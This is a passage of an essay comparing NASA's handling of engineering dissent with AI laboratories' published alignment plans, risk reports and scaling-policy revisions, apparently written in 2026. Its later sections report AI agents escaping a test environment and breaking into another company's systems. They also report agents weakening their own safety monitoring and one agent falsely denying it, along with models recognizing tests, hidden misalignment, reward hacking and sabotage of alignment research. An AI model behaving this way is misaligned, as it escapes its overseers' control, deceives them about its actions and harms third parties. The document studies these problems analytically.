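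The check could counter at least three of the signs of hardening in an engineering team. It keeps the hedge in writing, states the conditions, and could give each assumption an owner and a date. If engineers had applied it to the booster joint in 1984, they would have written a line such as "erosion stays below 0.090 inches, provided the ring seals". The eroded ring from 51-B would then have been clearly relevant to that condition.

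The evidence that the method improves judgement is thin. RAND researchers found in 2016 that intelligence reports using structured techniques tended to cover a wider range of outcomes, but that agencies had done little to test systematically whether the techniques made reports more accurate. Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) complained that agencies had adopted the techniques largely because they seemed sensible. The list could also become routine paperwork, as NASA's waiver for the booster joint did.

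### Giving engineers their own authority

All these methods leave the decision with the people who have a schedule to keep. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board instead recommended an independent technical authority that would own the Shuttle's technical requirements, be the only body able to waive them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, the managers who needed STS-113 to fly could not have chosen to classify the foam loss as an "action" rather than an anomaly.

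NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to do independent tests and analysis. Seven members of the group that oversaw the Shuttle's return to flight reported that the centre's head formally asked for a pause to evaluate new computer models of debris, and that the Shuttle programme ignored him (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*). The centre and others later carried out limited reviews.

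The models mattered because engineers were redesigning the fuel tank to fit them. Early results suggested that the wing panels could take an impact of 1,500 foot-pounds, and NASA made that number a requirement for the tank. Later tests on real panels showed that they could reliably withstand far less, but NASA had already modified tanks to meet the old figure. When a worst-case analysis showed that the orbiter could not survive the debris likely to hit it, the programme turned to a "best-estimate" analysis. Someone who was asked whether the tank would change once the final results were in said no, "that's why we're changing the models".

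Control over waivers is less effective if managers can avoid needing them. Crippen and colleagues found that critics had faulted the Shuttle programme so often for its many waivers that the programme had become reluctant to issue more. The tank project instead listed its unfinished certification work in a "Verification Limitations Document". Managers considered writing an "exception" into the rule against debris. They also accepted the risk of ice hitting the doors on the orbiter's underside because of "flight history", meaning that ice had not done critical damage there before.

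NASA had encouraged everyone to speak up, and they did. "More people were talking, but not many more were listening," wrote the seven, who were a minority of the group. They stressed that they were writing about the preparations with hindsight, and they didn't assess the technical authority. But they finished before the next flight, so its outcome did not influence their judgement. During that flight, STS-114, in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off a part of the tank that NASA had decided not to change. The foam missed the orbiter, and NASA stopped flying for another year.

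At the June 2006 review for the next flight, STS-121, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, formally dissented. Both recorded a "no-go" because foam on some small ramps could still come off and destroy the orbiter. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the orbiter was damaged, which both men accepted as a reason not to appeal. The Shuttle flew safely.

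This was a great improvement on 1986, when the senior officials responsible for the launch never heard the objection. In 2006 the person who took the risk knew he was taking it, knew who disagreed and had to give a reason. NASA later reorganized the technical authority around its engineering, safety and medical staff, with a formal route for taking dissent up to the administrator. The Shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia without losing a crew, which is encouraging, but nobody can say how much of that was due to the new authority. Even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, a run of 22 safe flights would have happened about 80% of the time, and NASA had also changed the tank, inspected the heat shield in orbit and kept rescue plans ready.

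### The heat shield on Artemis II

NASA's most recent test of how it handles dissent also involved a heat shield. In 2022 it sent an Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew on the Artemis I mission. Orion's shield is made of Avcoat, which is supposed to char and wear away gradually during re-entry. Instead, pieces of char broke off in more than a hundred places. The cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature, and NASA pointed out that a crew would have been safe.

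NASA went beyond the old argument from flight history and spent about two years looking for the cause. It concluded that gas had built up inside the Avcoat, which was not porous enough to let it out. Artemis I had dipped into the atmosphere, risen, and come down again, and between the two periods of strong heating the trapped gas cracked the char. Engineers reproduced the effect on the ground, and an independent review team agreed with the explanation.

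The heat shield for Artemis II was already attached to its capsule, and replacing it would have meant a long delay. In December 2024 NASA announced that it would keep the shield and change the flight path to shorten the gap between the two periods of heating. Later capsules would get a more porous version.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher who had flown on STS-114, was the most prominent critic. He argued that NASA still couldn't predict when cracks would start or how they would grow, that tests on small samples couldn't represent a whole shield, and that the agency was reasoning as it had before Columbia. In January 2026 Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, invited him and other outside experts to review the data with the engineers, and let reporters watch. Afterward Isaacman had full confidence in the shield. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who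 had served on the review team, also supported flying, but Camarda remained opposed.

Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and splashed down on April 10, 2026. Navy divers photographed the capsule's heat shield underwater soon afterwards (NASA, *Artemis II Heat Shield After Splashdown*, 2026). On October 15, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the shield "performed as expected". It had lost char in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to Lausson's *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* (2026).

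The safe landing is weak evidence about who was right. Camarda could think the flight was a mistake without thinking the crew would probably die. Suppose, with invented figures, that he put the chance of disaster at 1 in 20 and NASA put it at 1 in 1,000. By the odds rule, a safe return should raise an undecided person's confidence in NASA's estimate only from 50% to about 51%.

The count of damaged places is much better evidence. Under NASA's trapped-gas explanation, the new flight path should have greatly reduced the damage, and the damage fell by more than 90%. There was no particular reason to expect such a drop if the explanation was wrong. The O-ring engineers never got a result like this from their remedies. The evidence would be even stronger if NASA had published its expected number of losses before the flight, because "as expected" could otherwise describe a range of results. It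 also comes from only one flight, which had a different shield as well as a different path.

Camarda's complaint was partly about what NASA knew when it decided to put people on board, and nothing found after the flight can change that. A decision can be too risky and still turn out well, which is easy to forget, as the ratings of the imaginary project manager showed. NASA's tests may also have already justified the flight, in which case Camarda was asking for more certainty than anyone can have about a new spacecraft. To judge between the two views, someone would have to take the test data available in January 2026 and work out the worst shield performance consistent with them.

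Some coverage already leaves out detail about the result. The headline of *Artemis II* (Marín, 2026), an article by a Spanish space writer, includes the word "intact", while EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that testing continues. Nine losses are far fewer than 103, but the designers intended none. If a later Orion returns with twelve, its engineers will have to choose whether to compare that number with zero, nine or 103.

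## What AI laboratories have written about how hard alignment is, 2022–2026

AI companies have published many of their working assumptions in advance, whereas investigators had to search NASA's files for its assumptions about seals and foam after people had died. Since 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each explained how they plan to make advanced AI safe, and any such plan has to assume something about how hard alignment is.

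These texts are more useful here as design notes than as forecasts of which company will be right. A reader can ask what each plan relies on, what hedges it includes, what evidence would change it and who is responsible for rechecking it. If a hedge later disappears, the reader can look for new evidence that would justify the change.

### Three separate assumptions

Someone who says that alignment will probably be manageable may be assuming any of three things.

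1. Today's methods will extend to much stronger systems. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers of the kind they rated highly.
2. Misalignment will show itself before it is dangerous, so that developers can find it in tests or in minor incidents and correct it.
3. AI systems can help do the alignment research, including the parts that people can't do fast enough or at all.

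A company could be wrong about its methods and still have time to find better ones, provided the methods fail visibly on a system too weak to do much harm. But if misalignment can stay hidden, good test results are weak evidence that the methods work. Hidden misalignment would also make it harder to get useful help from AI, because researchers need to know whether their assistant is doing honest work.

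### OpenAI's plan, 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) relies mainly on building an AI system that can make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. The company knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one would be very difficult. But it thought it could "likely" build the research system "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas".

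OpenAI was optimistic for two reasons. It believed that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, so people could review research done by an AI. It also expected that such an AI would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, which should make it easier to align than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level abilities.

The company had some evidence that models can help people check work. When a model wrote critical comments on summaries, people found 50% more flaws in the summaries on average. The comments also helped when a person had deliberately written a plausible but wrong summary. That is encouraging, but a reader can check a summary against the original text, and a new alignment method has no such text to check against.

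OpenAI acknowledged risks in the plan. It did not expect human feedback to be enough to align AGI, and it warned that most lessons from current models might not be directly useful after a sharp break in how AI develops. It also warned that the weakest models able to help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned", in which case the company wouldn't get much help from them. That possibility threatens the whole plan, but OpenAI didn't say what result would show that the danger was real, or who would look for one.

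OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) kept the plan but was more critical of existing methods. The company wrote that these methods "will not scale to superintelligence" because they depend on people's ability to supervise AI, and people won't reliably be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI set up a new team, promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems. The team was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then apply vast amounts of computing power to its work.

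The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its methods caught them. This would directly test whether misalignment can be detected, at least for the kinds the researchers thought to create. OpenAI added in a footnote that models might one day detect and undermine supervision during training.

OpenAI no longer warned, as it had in 2022, that AI systems doing alignment research might be as hard to align as AGI, and it cited no result that would have settled the question. The plan now had a deadline of July 2027, and a footnote set a demanding standard by saying that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. The plan also had named leaders, but both left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded their team, though alignment work continued elsewhere in the company.

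### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a range of possible alignment difficulty, from very easy to impossible, and divides it into three parts without choosing a single level.

Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard alignment could be. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic aimed most of its research at the intermediate scenario, where it thought safety work would make the most difference. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence that safety techniques don't work and to raise the alarm.

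Because signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic also set itself a rule to always act on the assumption that it may be in one "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". This resembles Bratman's builder, who sets aside money for the highest bill without expecting it, but the word "may" makes Anthropic's rule much weaker, since the company undertook only to remember that the pessimistic scenario was possible. If it had assumed that scenario outright, its own reasoning would have ruled out building very advanced systems. How much caution the rule requires depends on what counts as sufficient evidence, which the company did not define.

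Anthropic was more doubtful than OpenAI that misalignment would be apparent. It warned that the worst cases "might look like optimistic scenarios" until someone had built very powerful AI. If its research went well, it expected to produce models that looked aligned even in very hard tests. That could mean either that alignment was easy or that the models were pretending to be aligned.

Suppose an aligned model passes a test 95% of the time, and so does a model that is only pretending to be aligned. The ratio is 1, so under the odds rule even a hundred passes should not change the company's confidence that its model is aligned. Now suppose researchers can examine the model's internal workings with a tool that passes 95% of aligned models but only half of the pretenders. A pass then favours alignment by 1.9 to 1, which raises a person's confidence from 50% to about 66%.

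Anthropic was pursuing one such tool, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand. The company called this a "big, risky bet" and thought that telling the two cases apart would be very difficult with interpretability and nearly impossible without it. Anthropic set no threshold, but it did say what sort of evidence should count and why ordinary test scores should not count for much.

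For rechecking, Anthropic planned in 2023 to let an independent organization evaluate its models' abilities and safety. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. It gave no date for either plan and did not name an evaluator.

### Google DeepMind's list

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) applied something close to the CIA handbook's key assumptions check to Google DeepMind's safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They listed five assumptions about how AI will come to match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

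| Assumption | What the plan does because of it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep developing through large-scale learning and search | Uses safety methods that fit today's training | If progress stalls, the danger shrinks too; if a different approach takes over, many of the plans no longer apply |
| AI will not stop at human ability | Uses AI to help people supervise AI | People could supervise AI directly, and some of the work was unnecessary |
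| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Favours methods that developers could apply quickly | With decades to spare, the plan neglects slower research that might make AI safer |
| AI might speed up its own development | Hands more safety work to AI | Developers have more time to react than the plan allows for |
| General ability will not make large sudden jumps | Tests methods step by step and defers the most extreme risks | A dangerous ability could arrive before the defences against it |

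Shah and colleagues give the most detail about the consequences of a wrong assumption in the case of learning and search. Several of the other consequences in the table follow from how the plan uses each assumption.

The assumptions about human ability, timing and self-acceleration are cautious. If they are wrong, the company will mostly have wasted effort. The assumption that there will be no sudden jumps is riskier, because if it is wrong, the plan has less protection.

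Self-acceleration is the only one of the five for which they give a mathematical model. It describes how the efficiency of AI software, A, grows once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c:

dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β + 1)

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much additional research effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is greater than 1, and each improvement speeds up the next by more than the added difficulty slows it down. Growth then keeps accelerating until something outside the model limits it.

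The data do not settle whether λ or β is larger. In computer chess, which has the best records, the estimated ratio of λ to β was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so 1 is only a little more than one standard error away. In four other fields the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shah and colleagues concluded that they should be prepared for runaway growth, which is reasonable given this uncertainty.

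Shah and colleagues assume that AI ability will not jump sharply relative to inputs such as computing power, data and research effort. They set no limit on how fast ability grows from month to month. The evidence for the assumption is fairly good. Researchers have predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points when extrapolating to ten times the computing power. Scores on single tasks sometimes leap, but seldom by more than 50 points. Some researchers argue that most of these leaps result from how people measure success and disappear with a smoother measure. Shah and colleagues rightly point out that this argument could rely on hindsight, since people may identify the smoother measure only after seeing the leap.

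Misalignment can stay hidden even if ability grows smoothly. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of tests if it didn't recognize them as tests, but behaves well whenever it does. Over four generations, its chance of recognizing a test rises from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90%. Testers will then see misbehaviour in 9% of tests, then 7%, 4% and 1%. This would look like steady progress in alignment, even though the model's underlying tendency to misbehave never changed.

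The second line of defence in Google DeepMind's plan treats the AI as an untrusted insider. It restricts what the AI can reach and monitors what it does, so that a misaligned model can't easily cause severe harm. This makes Google DeepMind less dependent on its training methods having worked.

The second line of defence gives less help with alignment research done by AI. Shah and colleagues treat automation as a way to speed up the research, and distinguish this from OpenAI's plan, which made automation the main aim. They expect that if superintelligence arrives, earlier AI systems will have to help align later ones. But they warn that a misaligned system could sabotage that work, and that novel research "may be hard to verify". They therefore disagree with OpenAI's 2022 claim that checking research is much easier than producing it. Reviewers who catch nine out of ten honest mistakes might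 still miss most of the flaws that a capable model chose because they were hard to spot.

Shah and colleagues propose rechecking their assumptions through stress tests, in which a red team tries to show that some assumption in an alignment plan is false. They set aside the risk that a system's goals might drift while it is in use, partly because AI was still poor at learning new skills from context, and they said it was important to keep monitoring that ability. This gives an unusually clear condition for reopening the question, since anyone reviewing the plan now could check whether the ability has improved enough. For the five main assumptions, they say they must stay ready to revise their approach, but they don't say who would do this or when.

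### How OpenAI's wording changed by 2026

OpenAI returned to all three questions in the autumn of 2026, so readers can compare its wording over four years. The fullest statement is *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the company's website by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

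Much of the essay concerns whether misalignment will be detectable. OpenAI's main way of finding it has been to read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so that training doesn't directly teach the model to hide anything. But Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems that the company often has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

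| | August 2022 | July 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods will extend | Human feedback is not enough for AGI but is a building block | Current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence" | No laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer | Hedge strengthened |
| Misalignment will show itself | Models might tell evaluators what they want to hear | Models might learn to undermine supervision | The main monitoring method is becoming less reliable | Hedge strengthened |
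| AI can help with the research | AI researchers may be as hard to align as AGI | That warning is missing | Still the plan, and the warning is still missing | Hedge dropped |
| Review condition | None stated | Convince other researchers; four-year goal | Outside bodies should enforce safety limits | Outside review strengthened; deadline not repeated |

The dropped hedge matters more now that OpenAI has become more pessimistic about the rest of alignment. Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalize to new situations, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". But without such a theory, it is hard to know whether to trust the AI that is helping. Researchers could still use its help if they could check it, just as a mathematician can accept a proof from anyone if a computer verifies each step. But nobody has a comparable check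 for the claim that a model will behave well in situations it has never encountered.

Still, a missing sentence is poor evidence that anyone at OpenAI stopped worrying. Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2022 and the 2023 texts. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes his March 2022 post warning that a system able to help with alignment might speed up general AI progress more than it sped up alignment. That warning does not appear in the company's text five months later. He may have changed his mind, an editor may have wanted a shorter list, or he may have thought the point suited his own readers better than the company's.

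The texts also had different purposes. In 2022 OpenAI was describing a research programme, and researchers usually list limitations. In 2023 it was recruiting, and a company that wants people to join a four-year project has a reason to call the problem "tractable". By 2026 Pachocki was arguing for slowdowns and international rules, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. The strengthened hedges are therefore no better a guide to private belief than the dropped one. The texts show what OpenAI was prepared to accept in public as a basis for its plans, and staff may have been more hopeful or less hopeful than that.

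Some assumptions are never written down, so comparing the wording of documents can't show whether anyone has dropped them. OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it looks for safety methods that work better as models become more capable, and that it learns from deploying systems in the real world. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that this approach depends on an unstated belief that AI can remain a "mere tool" indefinitely. OpenAI might reject that reading, but companies are unlikely to schedule reviews of assumptions that nobody has written down.

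### Measuring alignment and checking the measurements

OpenAI has also begun to examine its tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models acting as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, which means the tests were not measuring real behaviour accurately, though it seems reassuring that the models did better in real use.

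The cause seems to be what the models inferred about the test's purpose. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the score. A model that correctly infers the purpose could therefore score better without being any safer. This weakens the assumption that developers will see any misalignment in tests, though it is not evidence that the models were hiding bad intentions.

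OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026, describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to make a model misbehave, and explains where each falls short. Using several methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a model can recognize all three, good results from them may provide little more evidence than a good result from one.

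OpenAI has become more willing to say that alignment problems might delay its work. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, its chief executive acknowledged in 2026 that OpenAI may at times have to solve these problems with governments and other developers before moving on. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI went further and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A company would then have to demonstrate that misalignment would be visible, instead of assuming it. But OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be,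 who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

Outside checking has started on a smaller scale. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement for the research group's staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI, reviewing how well its internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure that scores it. Transluce is one of four assessors that signed agreements with the company in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September, which was to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

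Six weeks may be long enough to find weak tests. Checking whether alignment research done by AI is reliable would probably take longer, because the assessors would have to follow the research and see whether its conclusions held up on later models.

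## Whether AI laboratories are drifting or learning, 2025–2026

A drifting laboratory can look much like a learning one from outside, because both rewrite their policies, drop precautions and become more confident. A laboratory is learning if its people have found something out that justifies the changes, and drifting if they have lowered their standards without noticing.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make the fullest case for drift. They took four mechanisms from research on disasters, including Challenger and the 737 MAX, and looked for each in AI companies.

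### Four mechanisms

One mechanism is production pressure. Companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so a safety test that might delay a release starts to look like an obstacle. Barkett and colleagues think the burden of proof has already moved to the people who urge caution, as it did on the night before Challenger's launch. The pressure is surely real, but their evidence for the shift is weak. Three of the four works they cite for it date from 2014 to 2018, before ChatGPT existed. Participants' testimony showed what happened at Thiokol, but little comparable material exists on how companies decide to release an AI model.

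Success also gives AI laboratories false assurance. Each generation of models that companies release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.

The third is structural secrecy. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work in separate parts of a company, so a worrying result may never reach the people who decide on a release. The main evidence is that several safety researchers resigned publicly and said their employers put products first. But a resignation may only show that the researcher lost an argument, in which case the executives had heard the concern. Some companies also work against this secrecy. Anthropic, for example, promises in its policy to give regular staff the unredacted versions of its risk reports.

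The last is weak outside oversight. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing's employees did certification work for the FAA. Oversight of AI has always been weak, although Barkett and colleagues describe this as an erosion, and outsiders got more access in 2026 than before. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has run trial risk assessments with five companies, but it still depends on those companies for access.

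Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their disasters because investigators had documented them well, so the cases can't show how often the same conditions end harmlessly. They also concede that the resignations and policy revisions would look the same if the companies were learning and adapting under difficult conditions, so these events are consistent with drift but don't prove it.

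### What ten quiet releases are worth

False assurance is the easiest of the four mechanisms to check with arithmetic. If alignment is easy, the chance of ten releases in a row without a catastrophe might be 99%. If alignment is hard, but in a way that does serious harm only in systems stronger than today's, the chance might still be 97%. Ten releases without a catastrophe would then favour the easy case by 99 to 97, which would move someone who thought the two cases equally likely from 50% to 50.5% confidence that alignment is easy.

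If a model would pass a test 90% of the time when alignment is easy and 40% of the time when it is hard, one pass raises the same person's confidence that alignment is easy from 50% to 69%. It would take about 400 independent quiet releases to have the same effect.

These numbers are invented, and someone could reasonably dispute the 97%. A person who thinks hard alignment would have caused a catastrophe by now might put it at 60%, and ten quiet releases would then raise that person's confidence in the easy case to 62%. So people who disagree about what a good record proves are often disagreeing about whether misalignment would have become visible yet.

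Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes four claims to support its argument that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. The first is that experience with earlier models suggests so. The others rest on adversarially designed training, the way the company trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. The report also lists ways the company could be wrong, including that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

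This argument is better than the argument from 112 flights that NASA heard before STS-113, because past success is only one of its four reasons and its conclusion is still hedged. A reviewer could check how much the first claim matters by deleting it and asking whether "very unlikely" still follows.

### Two policy revisions

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test for telling drift from learning. Policy changes should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting. Under drift, the language should also become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched. They suggest coding every published revision and comparing it with a timeline of events, but they have not done this themselves.

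Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its scaling policy is the obvious test case. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had earlier promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

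Among the several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was a safety finding that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

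That finding alone doesn't justify the change, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has at least as much reason to be willing to pause as before. Anthropic argued that ambiguous results make a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act, and that one company may be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It called this a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, the world could become more dangerous. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

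On the pause, the revision responds to competitors and politics more than to safety evidence. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on what competitors do: when it has a clear lead, and when all its rivals with comparable models can show that they have contained the catastrophic risk and it has yet to match them.

OpenAI had made a smaller change of the same kind in April 2025. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. The clause responded to something a competitor might do, so by the test it counts towards drift.

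The table applies the test to these changes and to some others from the same policies.

| Change | Direction | Company's reason | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full tests every six months, not three | Looser | Frequent rounds crowded out more thorough work | Neither |
| Anthropic, October 2024: new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Stricter | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risks | Learning |
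| OpenAI, April 2025: may adjust safeguards to a rival's | Looser | A rival's release could change the level of risk | Drift |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no promise to pause alone | Looser | Rivals might carry on; some safeguards need collective action | Mostly drift |
| Anthropic, February 2026: regular public risk reports | Stricter | A trial report in 2025 proved useful | Learning |

Five hand-picked changes are weak evidence, and the test is also limited because a company chooses which reasons to publish. Timing can't show whether a lab is drifting or learning either, because so much happens in AI. If rivals release important models at random, about once every three weeks, there is a 76% chance that at least one came out in the month before any given revision. Researchers would need to decide in advance which events count, and the people coding the revisions shouldn't know the dates.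 A lab may also loosen a rule because it has learned that a danger is smaller than people feared.

A more basic problem with calling the February change drift is that Anthropic announced what it was giving up, explained why, and kept the old versions online. The people at NASA who accepted eroded seals, by contrast, did not see themselves as lowering a standard. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. They may be right, but openly breaking a commitment is a different failure from drift.

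The change also doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff think alignment has become easier. It introduces a new working assumption, that the world could become less safe if Anthropic paused alone, and removes a point at which someone would have had to stop and check. An employee who joins in 2028 will find a policy without the pause and may take that as normal, as newcomers at NASA did with decisions they inherited.

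### How laboratories classify their anomalies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot", the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). This choice of words is mildly encouraging, because in the experiments by Tinsley and colleagues, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened became more careful afterwards.

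By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). Reports of anomalies on the Shuttle programme fell before each of its two disasters, whereas OpenAI's list is growing. A company that had come to see misbehaviour as normal would be unlikely to publish such a list. But most of the cases came out months after they happened, and outsiders don't know how many others there were.

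OpenAI's explanations of these incidents matter more than the number of incidents. On October 20 the company described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that the company said this might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

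"Over-persistence" could become a label like "turnaround issue", which let NASA's managers stop asking about foam. It would be a good explanation if someone tested it. An agent that merely tries too hard to finish its task should interfere with monitoring only when the monitoring blocks that task, and should have no particular reason to lie about the interference later, so the false denial does not fit this explanation well. For now OpenAI has left the question open, as NASA's own rules required for a result nobody understood. If the next five incidents get the same label without anyone running the test, that will be the fourth sign of hardening.

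Anthropic's August risk report is a more detailed example of how a hedge gets lost. The company's policy has a threshold for AI roughly doubling the company's pace of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold in force since July is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. This matters because faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment.

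Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less certain in the private version. There it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

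"Just below two, plausibly above" became "not yet by a factor of 2" between two versions of the same document. This is uncertainty absorption, which doesn't require anyone to lie, and here it removed a hedge that favoured caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from that July's models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

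Anthropic corrected the error, if it was one, within three months, during which an outsider had read both versions. The company told investors in early November that it might soon meet the threshold, and on November 10, in an amended S-1 securities filing, that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. By comparison, NASA's tracking system still listed the booster joint as having a backup three years after the agency had officially decided otherwise.

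Other parts of the August report are not what one would expect from a company that was drifting. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, says that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safeguards against misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because the company was revealing alarming things it did not have to.

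The outside checks are still limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Reviewers at NASA similarly relied on the booster group for all their data. METR saw far more when it studied how fast research was speeding up, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. This is ordinary secrecy rather than Vaughan's structural kind, since everyone knows that information is being withheld, but the public still has to rely on METR's word.

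### What staff say they believe

Nobody has published a good survey of how hard laboratory staff think alignment is. The surveys in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, are instead about how useful the models are for research.

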